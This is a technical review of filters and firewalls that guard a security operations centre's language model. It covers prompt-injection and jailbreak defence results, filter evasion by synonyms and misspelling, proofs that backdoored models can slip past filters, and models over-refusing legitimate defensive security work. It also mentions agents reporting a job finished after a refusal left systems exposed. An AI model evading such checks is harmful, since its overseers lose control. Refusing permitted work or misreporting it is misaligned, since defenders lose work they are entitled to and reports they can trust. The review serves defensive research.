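Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. The lower figure probably means the adapted attack was weak, since a defence should not work better against an attacker who knows about it. Narisetty and colleagues used a single attack template and presented the result as one small data point. A language model writes Progent's rules, which a SOC would want a person to check.

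*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast within one system. A boundary outside the model controls which actions the model may authorise. No adaptive attacker could authorise an action or change the requested operation, even with full knowledge of the system, and the boundary's guarantee is mathematical. A second defence, within the model's processing, is meant to stop the model from following planted instructions. This defence weakened modestly under adaptive attack, and according to the paper, defences of this kind can be measured and improved but never guaranteed.

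Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested how long defences last. They gave a chatbot three secrets and had another model try to extract them, with ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. The attacking model learned from each round's replies.

| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's message | 39 |
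| Written security rules | 49 |
| Marking the user's message as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules repeated before and after the message | 277 |
| Fixed filter on the output | None in 500 |
| All of these together | None in 500 |

None of the defences in the table had leaked all the secrets in the first 25 rounds, so most would have looked adequate in a short test. Without the output filter, the combined defences still leaked in only 23 of 5,000 attacks, and no leak contained a complete secret.

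The output filter's perfect record is less impressive than it looks because the filter and the scoring program both checked replies for exact pieces of the protected text. An altered version of a secret would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak, a weakness that Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. They report 15,000 attacks without a leak, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. The test does establish that an attacker cannot use persuasion to get a match past a fixed check.

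Guard models have also had some good results. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared seven safeguards against jailbreaks. A guard model reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six made no clear difference. The study also illustrates a problem with automatic grading, because the grading model sometimes refused to assess a reply. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated the attack success rate by seven to nine percentage points.

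*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defences. With a small Qwen3 model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the adaptive ones 41.8%. The paper attributes part of the gap to defences that judge only the incoming text, without checking whether the agent's behaviour still serves the user's task.

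More training examples do not necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that defending models became less resistant as the attacking models became stronger.

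An attack may fail because the test was inadequate, so its failure doesn't prove that a defense is secure. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method that makes agents more resistant to planted instructions, tried an automatic tool that adapts its attacks. In most cases the tool never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper left the runs out of its results rather than presenting them as near-perfect security, and called resistance to adaptive attacks an open question.

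### Why no filter can judge every output by its meaning

Experiments cannot show whether a better filter would eventually stop every attack. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, approached that question mathematically. They define a filter f that passes a text x unchanged if it belongs to a set P of permitted texts, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text x′, such as a refusal:

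f(x) = x if x is in P, and x′ otherwise

The first argument is that no general method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, unless the filter's rules permit all behaviours or none.

The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. They argue that the problem remains hard in practice, as decades of work on detecting malware suggest. The theorem also allows a filter that rejects every program it cannot verify, which would block all harmful scripts but also many harmless ones.

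Their second argument applies to texts of limited length, and rests on three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its output in any reversible code that a user describes.
- A coded version of a forbidden text is just as forbidden as the original if the recipient can decode it.
- The filter sees only the output and does not know which codes the recipient knows.

Every permitted text stands for a forbidden one under some code. The filter cannot rule out that the recipient knows this code, so it has to forbid the permitted text as well. P must therefore contain either every text or none.

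The proof is sound, but its standard is strict because it forbids any text that could conceivably be a coded message. A filter with a small risk of misses can still be useful. Glukhov and colleagues note that the result does not strictly cover filters that read the model's input along with its output, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

Their third argument is that harmless parts can form a harmful whole. They write a forbidden text w as

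w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each part e is acceptable and S is the structure that combines them. If a user collects the parts in separate conversations, a filter that sees one conversation at a time cannot recognise w. The user has to know S already, which limits the danger when the harm lies in the knowledge itself. But Glukhov and colleagues point out that a tool may do the combining. A SIEM that applies two suppression rules together, for instance, may hide an attack that neither rule would have hidden alone.

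### Filters weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) base their results on cryptography. They study a filter that screens prompts to an untrusted model. The filter's designers can query the model but cannot examine its weights, and the filter runs much faster than the model. The researchers consider this speed difference realistic because a team with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the untrusted model.

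The first theorem depends on time-lock puzzles. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a set number of steps, t, and running computers in parallel does not speed it up. If the model has time for t steps and the filter does not, the model can read a harmful instruction locked in a puzzle but the filter cannot. Ball and colleagues prove that, if these puzzles exist, then for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish hostile prompts from innocent ones. The innocent prompts must be varied enough for the hostile ones to resemble them.

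Two further theorems are more relevant to compromised weights. They assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, through either a shared secret or a published key. The filter can then fail even if it is more powerful than the model, as long as it cannot break the cryptography. A backdoored model could hold such a secret, so no filter on its input could be certain of finding the trigger.

Output filtering also has a proven limit. For any ordinary model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a measure of harm. The second model's outputs are harmful by that measure, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the ordinary model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Neither the model nor the filter has access to the measure, which represents the outputs' real-world consequences.

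Another of their theorems extends the result to filters that edit prompts, provided there are watermarks (hidden marks in text) that survive the edits.

The theorems prove that such models can exist, but not that GLM-5.2 or any other particular model is one. The researchers acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

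Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. A SOC that runs an open-weight model can also inspect the model's internals, such as its activations. Their theorems do not cover this kind of inspection, but there is no proof that it works either.

### Tools with few permitted actions

None of these results proves that a filter must fail when the tool behind it accepts only a narrow set of requests. Suppose the EDR software accepts only one type of request from the model, which is to isolate a laptop on a list of 400. An attacker might hide an instruction in a log so well that no input filter could find it, but the model still could not isolate the payroll server, because its request would have to name that server, which is not on the list. The argument about codes does not apply to the EDR software because the software does not decode secret messages.

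Both groups of researchers allow for this case. Ball and colleagues write that output filters are trivial to build where it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues propose a small set of approved templates that a team can check exhaustively in advance, with blanks for details such as a name or a date. The Language Converter Firewall's closed list of keys and values follows a similar principle.

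A team can check every combination of permitted actions only if the set of actions is very small. If the model can take or skip each action and order doesn't matter, ten actions give 1,024 combinations and forty give more than a trillion. Glukhov and colleagues warn that exhaustive checking can become impractical for this reason. A limit on the total, such as ten isolated laptops an hour, is easier to enforce than a list of every acceptable combination. Any field that accepts free text also brings back the problem of judging meaning.

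Limiting a tool to a short list of actions does not make it safe if one of those actions can do serious harm. Even if a tool only lets the model close or escalate alerts, a backdoored model could close a genuine one. Whether a particular closure is right depends on the evidence, and neither paper proves that this is always impossible to judge. The team could avoid the question by only letting the model move alerts up the analysts' queue, but the analysts would then still have to look at every alert, which would lose much of the time the model was meant to save.

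### The National Cyber Security Centre's position

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view from engineering experience. In December 2025, David C, one of its technical directors, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be prevented as thoroughly as SQL injection can be.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database treats commands and data differently. A language model receives both as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, whoever wrote each part. Marking some of the text as data, or training the model to ignore instructions in it, makes attacks harder but does not guarantee that the model will ignore those instructions.

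David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Engineers can normally fix this in ordinary software, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only make it less likely and limit the damage.

The advice that follows is largely consistent with the designs in GitHub's and Microsoft's work:

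- Rely on ordinary code to limit what the system can do, more than on keeping malicious text away from the model.
- When the model reads somebody's text, reduce its privileges to those of that person.
- Do not depend on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword a request.
- Record inputs, outputs and tool calls, and investigate calls that fail.
- Distrust products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

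David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a job if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. In a SOC, this might rule out a model that reads logs containing attackers' text and isolates servers unsupervised, but still allow one that drafts summaries.

OpenAI similarly said that month that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

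The NCSC argues from how models work, and David C says only that there is a "good chance" the problem will never be properly solved. This is compatible with models that resist nearly every attack in practice. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model could resist deception better than a person does, and companies already trust people with dangerous tools. But those people also work under controls, such as a bank's transfer limits, which stay in place however clever the staff are.

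### What an imperfect filter costs an attacker

The main reply to this pessimism is that an imperfect filter can still be worth having, because attackers may give up if a bypass takes hours rather than seconds. According to The Decoder, OpenAI concedes that firm guarantees are difficult but expects quick detection and countermeasures to reduce the real risk considerably over time.

There is good evidence that some attacks now take more effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and reports that finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert effort on one as on the other. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models.

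Anthropic's results support the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues report that the testers who found universal jailbreaks against the company's older classifiers needed 27 hours on average. The only one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, though a single discovery is a weak basis for comparison. Some attacks also made the protected model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The researchers worry about this variation because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

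The usual attack success rate hides these differences because it counts an attack that works at once the same as one that takes a hundred tries. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a measure that gives full credit for immediate success, less for each additional step, and none for failure. Such a measure would help a SOC compare two filters, because the number of tries affects the SOC's chance of noticing the attack.

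Repeated attempts can get past even a good defence. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, working as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after a hundred would be above 99%. The lower observed rate suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks.

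In a SOC, an outside attacker usually gets much less feedback than these testers did, and each failed attempt may add a suspicious entry to the log. David C similarly argues that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a burst of failed tool calls may be an early warning. Lightweight detectors are useful for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues, among the strongest critics of these detectors, accept that they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

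This advantage shrinks if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and an open-source guard model, run them together and test unlimited attacks without appearing in the SOC's logs. The team can make this rehearsal less accurate by keeping its guard's instructions, thresholds and extra training private. An attacker who can alter the model's weights has an even easier task. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that safeguards have improved far less for models whose weights an attacker can change. An attacker who planted a backdoor before the SOC downloaded its model has already done most of the work by the time the filter checks any output.

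## Errors, delay and blocked security work

On most days nobody tries to get past the filter, and nearly every output it checks is sound. Most of its mistakes therefore affect ordinary work, and checking delays every output.

### Why most blocks are false

Precision is the share of a filter's blocks that are correct. It depends on three rates:

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of outputs that are harmful, s is the share of harmful outputs that the filter catches, and f is the share of sound outputs that it blocks.

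In a hypothetical SOC, a model produces 50,000 outputs a day, of which 50 are harmful, so the harmful share, p, is 0.001. The filter catches 90% of the harmful outputs and blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 45 harmful outputs and about 500 harmless ones, and lets five harmful ones through. About 8% of its blocks are correct. If an analyst spends three minutes reviewing each block, the reviews take about 27 hours a day, which is more than three eight-hour shifts.

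Catching more of the harmful outputs would hardly help, because a filter that caught all 50 would still be right in only 9% of its blocks. To be right in half its blocks, the original filter could block no more than about one sound output in 1,100. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) cites Axelsson's finding that small false-alarm rates overwhelm security analysts when attacks are as rare as they are in practice.

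The problem is often hard to see in published tests because they contain so many attacks. If half the outputs in a test were harmful, 99% of the invented filter's blocks would be correct. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) checked eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None varied that share.

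Abbasi and colleagues calculated how their own detectors would perform if 2% of an agent's sessions were hijacked. One detector that had scored respectably on the usual measure would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. They also tested AlignmentCheck, the part of Meta's LlamaFirewall that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. Using an open Llama model, 9.6% of AlignmentCheck's alerts would be correct. The researchers used only the published prompt, so the full product may behave differently.

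Two other papers report rates that can be used in the formula. *StepShield* (2026) compares a language-model judge with a pattern-based guard on agents that exceed their instructions. At the test set's 8.1% rate of misbehaviour, 60% of the judge's alerts were correct. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on the planted instructions in AgentDojo. The last column below applies each pair of rates to the invented SOC.

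| Filter | Harmful items caught | Sound items blocked | Blocks that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Model judge in *StepShield* | 95.4% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Pattern-based guard in *StepShield* | 86% | 78% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 on AgentDojo | 54% | 10% | 0.5% |

The result depends heavily on p, and p depends on what the team counts as harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8%, an estimate of the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, but only as the closest available substitute. If wrongly closed alerts count as harmful, p in a SOC could be nearly as high. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests, at least 7% of all alerts were attacks that GPT-4.1 wrongly dismissed. At that rate, the invented filter would be right in 87% of its blocks. It would probably catch fewer than 90% of such mistakes, though, because a wrong closure looks much like a correct one.

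### Adding a second filter

A second filter that also misses 10% of harmful outputs seems to promise a tenfold cut in misses. The chance that both filters miss an output is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the two filters fail independently, the last term is 10%, and the five misses a day fall to one every two days. If the second filter misses everything the first misses, the last term is 100%, and five harmful outputs a day still get through. The actual value is usually in between, since an output that gets past one filter is probably harder to judge than most.

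The team also has to decide what happens when the filters disagree. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls one policy "screening", where an objection from either stage is enough, and the other "confirmation", where both must object. With two copies of the invented filter's error rates, the daily figures would be:

| Policy | Harmful outputs let through | Sound outputs blocked |
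|---|---|---|
| One filter | 5 | 500 |
| Screening, independent errors | 0.5 | 994 |
| Confirmation, independent errors | 9.5 | 5 |
| Either policy, identical errors | 5 | 500 |

Confirmation would make 89% of the blocks correct and add four or five misses a day, but it helps less when both filters wrongly block the same input. A report that quotes an attacker's commands may well trigger both filters, and two guard models that read the same log may be misled by the same false explanation. Pairing a guard model with a fixed check on fields the attacker cannot write works better than pairing it with another guard model, because the fixed check fails for different reasons.

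### Why security work resembles an attack

A filter that flags text for resembling harmful content will flag much of the legitimate work in a security operations center (SOC). A sound incident report may quote the malware, list the commands the intruder typed and name the stolen credentials. Scale Labs, the research arm of the AI company Scale AI, notes that defenders also scan their own systems for weaknesses and take attackers' tools apart.

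Kisielewicz and colleagues measured a version of this with Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe. Such a model reads an input once and returns a probability instead of writing an answer. They took web requests that exploit known flaws and replaced the attack in each with a legitimate value. Jev still sent 37% of these harmless requests for further examination, apparently because of their general shape.

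Talos's case for a "safety penalty" draws on a study of refusals by the models themselves. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend working systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

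| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Telling the models that the work was authorised made them more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements and asked for the same tasks again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authority with attempts to trick them.

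The exact percentages deserve some doubt. All three models date from 2024, and a program counted the refusals by searching for set phrases such as "could be used for", which a helpful answer about hardening a server might also contain. In a sample of 200 replies, the program counted 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%.

The zero for log analysis is especially misleading. The program put each request into the first category that matched, and it checked log analysis last. It therefore counted a request about a log that also mentioned malware or a breach under another category.

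More recent experience suggests that log analysis can trigger many refusals. In August 2026, Cisco Talos asked models to decide whether a set of 80,054 log records was real or synthetic. In early tests with Anthropic's Fable, safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts, even though Talos used an account in Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals, which is supposed to relax the safeguards. Talos therefore left Fable out of the comparison. Claude Sonnet 5 had no blocked attempts at its low and medium reasoning settings, but ten across the three higher ones.

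### Whether a firewall would bring the refusals back

A SOC that gave up a hosted model because of its refusals could bring them back by installing the wrong filter. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests the models had refused. Predictions based on a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning scored 0.827, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.572 for predictions based only on attack words and claims of authorisation. The models apparently refused requests whose meaning was close to something harmful. A semantic firewall that measures similarity to a list of forbidden content would also block such requests, and a guard model trained on such content might too.

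A filter that assesses consequences can avoid this. It can pass an attack command quoted in a summary, provided the program that displays the summary treats the command as text, and scrutinise tool calls instead. It can also check the SOC's own records to see whether the work is authorised, whereas a hosted model usually has to rely on what the user says.

Cisco Talos wants organisations to control their own safeguards and says in its newsletter that a security team should be able to lift particular ones temporarily, with authorisation. Lifting a safeguard during an attack is risky, however, because a misled or backdoored model could do the most damage then. The analyst can still open a report that the firewall has held, whereas a refused request produces no report.

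Blocks cause more trouble when no one is watching. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may be unable to rephrase a refused request, and may leave a system exposed while reporting the job as finished. Telling the agent about each refusal, as *Kairos* does, would help, but the firewall also needs to notify the analyst and keep the case open until someone deals with the blocked step.

### Delay

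The fairest simple measure of added delay is the difference in 95th-percentile response time with and without the filter:

added delay = P95(with filter) − P95(without filter)

P95 is the time within which 95% of responses arrive. A filter that is very slow for one output in ten can still have a low median delay, but its P95 will be high. P95 can still miss slow checks if they affect fewer than one output in twenty, so a team should separately time the outputs that get extra checks.

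Few published figures use this definition, and many come from vendors. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* gives typical delays of under 5 milliseconds for pattern matching, 15 to 50 for a trained classifier and 25 to 150 for a small language model as judge. In *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, a small personal experiment, zihaoliu found that NeMo Guardrails added 443 milliseconds at the median, or 6.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. The author had expected the time to triple because the toolkit made three model calls per request instead of one.

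These delays add up when agents are used. NVIDIA (2026) estimates that checking every message, model reply and tool call could take tens or even hundreds of decisions in one session. A hundred checks of 150 milliseconds, run one after another, would add 15 seconds. That would annoy a chatbot user but matter less in Canale's simulated company, where containing an attack typically took nine minutes or more.

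NVIDIA's post promotes its own hardware for this work. According to the post's AI-generated summary, the median delay for decisions by the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 was 11 times lower on NVIDIA's new chips than on the comparison hardware, and the 95th-percentile delay (P95) was 26 times lower. In the same summary, P95 on the new chips is within 2% of the median. These figures imply that P95 on the comparison hardware was about 2.4 times its median, so it would be a mistake to rely on medians.

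### Cost

Quick checks have become cheap. Kisielewicz and colleagues put the cost of screening ten million web requests a day at $93,000 a year with Jev and $614,000 with Clef, a larger decision model from Cloudflare. At the same price per item, screening the invented SOC's 50,000 outputs a day would cost about $465 or $3,070 a year. A filter that also reads the evidence would cost more. If it read a hundred times as much text per decision, Clef would cost about $307,000 a year.

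Red Hat has compared Jev with its own guardrails on safety, cost and delay (Cyril, 2026, *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*). The choice between them matters most for checks that run on every output.

Large providers report very different overheads. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic estimates that the staged successor to its first Constitutional Classifiers adds roughly 1% to computing costs, down from 23.7% for the first version. *Exstill* also reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model for misaligned behaviour, at what OpenAI calls a significant computing cost.

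Thorough reviews are far more expensive. In Talos's log test, a panel of four reviewers running on GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting scored 96 out of 100, took 34 minutes and cost $55 at list prices, including failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna at its lowest setting took just over three minutes and cost 39 cents, but scored 58. Sending all 545 of the hypothetical filter's daily blocks to the better panel would cost about $30,000 a day, compared with about $210 for the cheaper one. These are rough upper estimates, because checking a single output should take less work than reading 80,000 log records. Talos also found that more reasoning did not reliably improve the answers, and Luna's scores fell when it reasoned for longer.

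### Staged filters

Anthropic's two-stage classifiers are an example of a staged filter, in which a test that uses little compute selects what a more compute-intensive one examines. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to work by Viola and Jones in 2001 on finding objects in images, where a quick test discarded most of the picture and slower tests examined the doubtful parts.

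If the first stage costs c₁ per output, the second costs c₂, and the first settles a share a of outputs by itself, the average cost is:

c₁ + (1 − a)c₂

Using two stages is cheaper than running the second stage on every output only if a, the share of outputs the first stage settles, is greater than c₁/c₂, the first stage's cost per output divided by the second's. For example, a first stage that costs a tenth as much as the second has to settle more than a tenth of the outputs. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that this share can gradually fall as the work changes, until the first stage costs more than it saves. The first stage also delays every output that goes on to the second.

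The saving reduces security because the second stage cannot catch an output it never receives. If the first stage forwards only 90% of harmful outputs to the second, the whole filter misses the other 10% even if the second stage is perfect.

Many staged filters escalate uncertain cases from the first stage to a later one. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a filter that escalates any output whose score falls within a margin, δ, of 0.5. A larger δ reduces misses but requires more processing. This works only if the outputs that the first stage misclassifies have scores inside the margin.

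Kisielewicz and colleagues found that a detector may confidently misjudge attacks unlike those it was trained on. They trained detectors on six families of web attack and tested them on a seventh. ModernBERT, a small language model, gave 37% to 60% of the attacks in one unfamiliar family less than a 5% chance of being an attack, depending on the training run. When the researchers let it escalate 5% of harmless traffic, it escalated between 50% and 81% of that family's attacks. Jev and Clef, which had no training on the team's data, escalated at least 97.6% of every family, although their original training may have included these public attacks. A standard set of fixed rules, used as the first stage of a cascade, escalated at least 89% of each family but only 73% of exploits for recent flaws.

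A June 2026 experiment with a simulated robot shows how completely a firewall's first stage can determine the result. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) put a "hybrid semantic firewall" in front of a robot that takes instructions from a language model. The first stage searched each incoming message for suspicious words and patterns. It passed clean messages straight to the robot's model, blocked any that named two destinations, and sent other suspicious messages to a small Llama model to judge.

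The firewall stopped every attack of a known type. Dorzhiev then wrote 19 disguised attacks and ran each 30 times, and 58 of the 570 attempts succeeded. All 58 came from two attacks, one using synonyms and the other altered spelling. In every successful case, the first stage had marked the message as clean, so the Llama model in the second stage never saw it. The experiment doesn't show whether the second stage would have recognised those attacks.

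Dorzhiev suggests adding a stage that compares the meaning of each message with known attacks, but has not tested it. The firewall wrongly blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but 20 are too few to estimate the rate of false blocks reliably. It checked the model's input, whereas a SOC's filter would check its output.

For a SOC, the safest remedy is to let some outputs skip the lightweight first stage. Every suppression rule and every request to isolate a server could go directly to the more intensive second stage, however harmless it looks. The team could also send the second stage a random sample of the outputs that the first has passed, to estimate how many harmful ones it misses. This estimate would take a long time, because if five harmful outputs get through each day, a 1% sample would find one about every 20 days.

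### When the filter fails

Filters can crash, time out or return answers that the surrounding software cannot use. A filter "fails closed" if it then blocks everything and "fails open" if it lets everything through. Splunk advises teams to choose between the two before an outage, and to have critical checks fail closed and minor ones fail open. Dorzhiev's firewall blocked a message after any error.

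Failures may be more common than a team expects. In Talos's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned its report in an invalid format in 10 of 27 attempts at one setting and 15 of 29 at a higher one. If a guard model failed that often, a fail-closed filter would block more than a third of the SOC's outputs. A hosted guard might also refuse to read the evidence, as Fable's safeguards did.

Suppose the guard model stops responding at 02:30, while the attacker is still copying records from the customer database. If the filter then blocks everything, it also blocks the model's request to isolate the server, and the theft continues until an analyst intervenes. If the filter lets everything through, the server is isolated immediately, but the rule suppressing alerts about the service account also takes effect. An attacker may also have caused the failure deliberately. Kisielewicz and colleagues consider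 attackers who try to exhaust the slow stage with harmless requests that look unusual. These are hard to reject because real customers send them too.

Neither policy suits every output. *HydroJEV* (2026), a system that screens water networks for attacks and faults, always sends a case to a reviewer when its fast check fails, rather than assuming that all is well. A SOC could do the same for outputs that can wait. For urgent ones, it could fall back on its fixed checks, which still work when the guard model fails.

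| Output | While the guard model is down |
|---|---|
| Summary | Show it to the analyst, marked as unchecked |
| SIEM query | Run it under the read-only account, with the usual limits on time and volume |
| Suppression rule | Hold it until the guard returns |
| Isolation of a staff laptop | Allow it, up to the hourly limit |
| Isolation of a server | Ask an analyst, who can use the EDR console directly |

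If the gateway goes down, none of these requests can reach the tools, because only the gateway holds the passwords. Analysts then need their own logins for the EDR console and the SIEM, and they need to have practised using them. Switching the gateway off during an exercise would show whether they can isolate a server without it.
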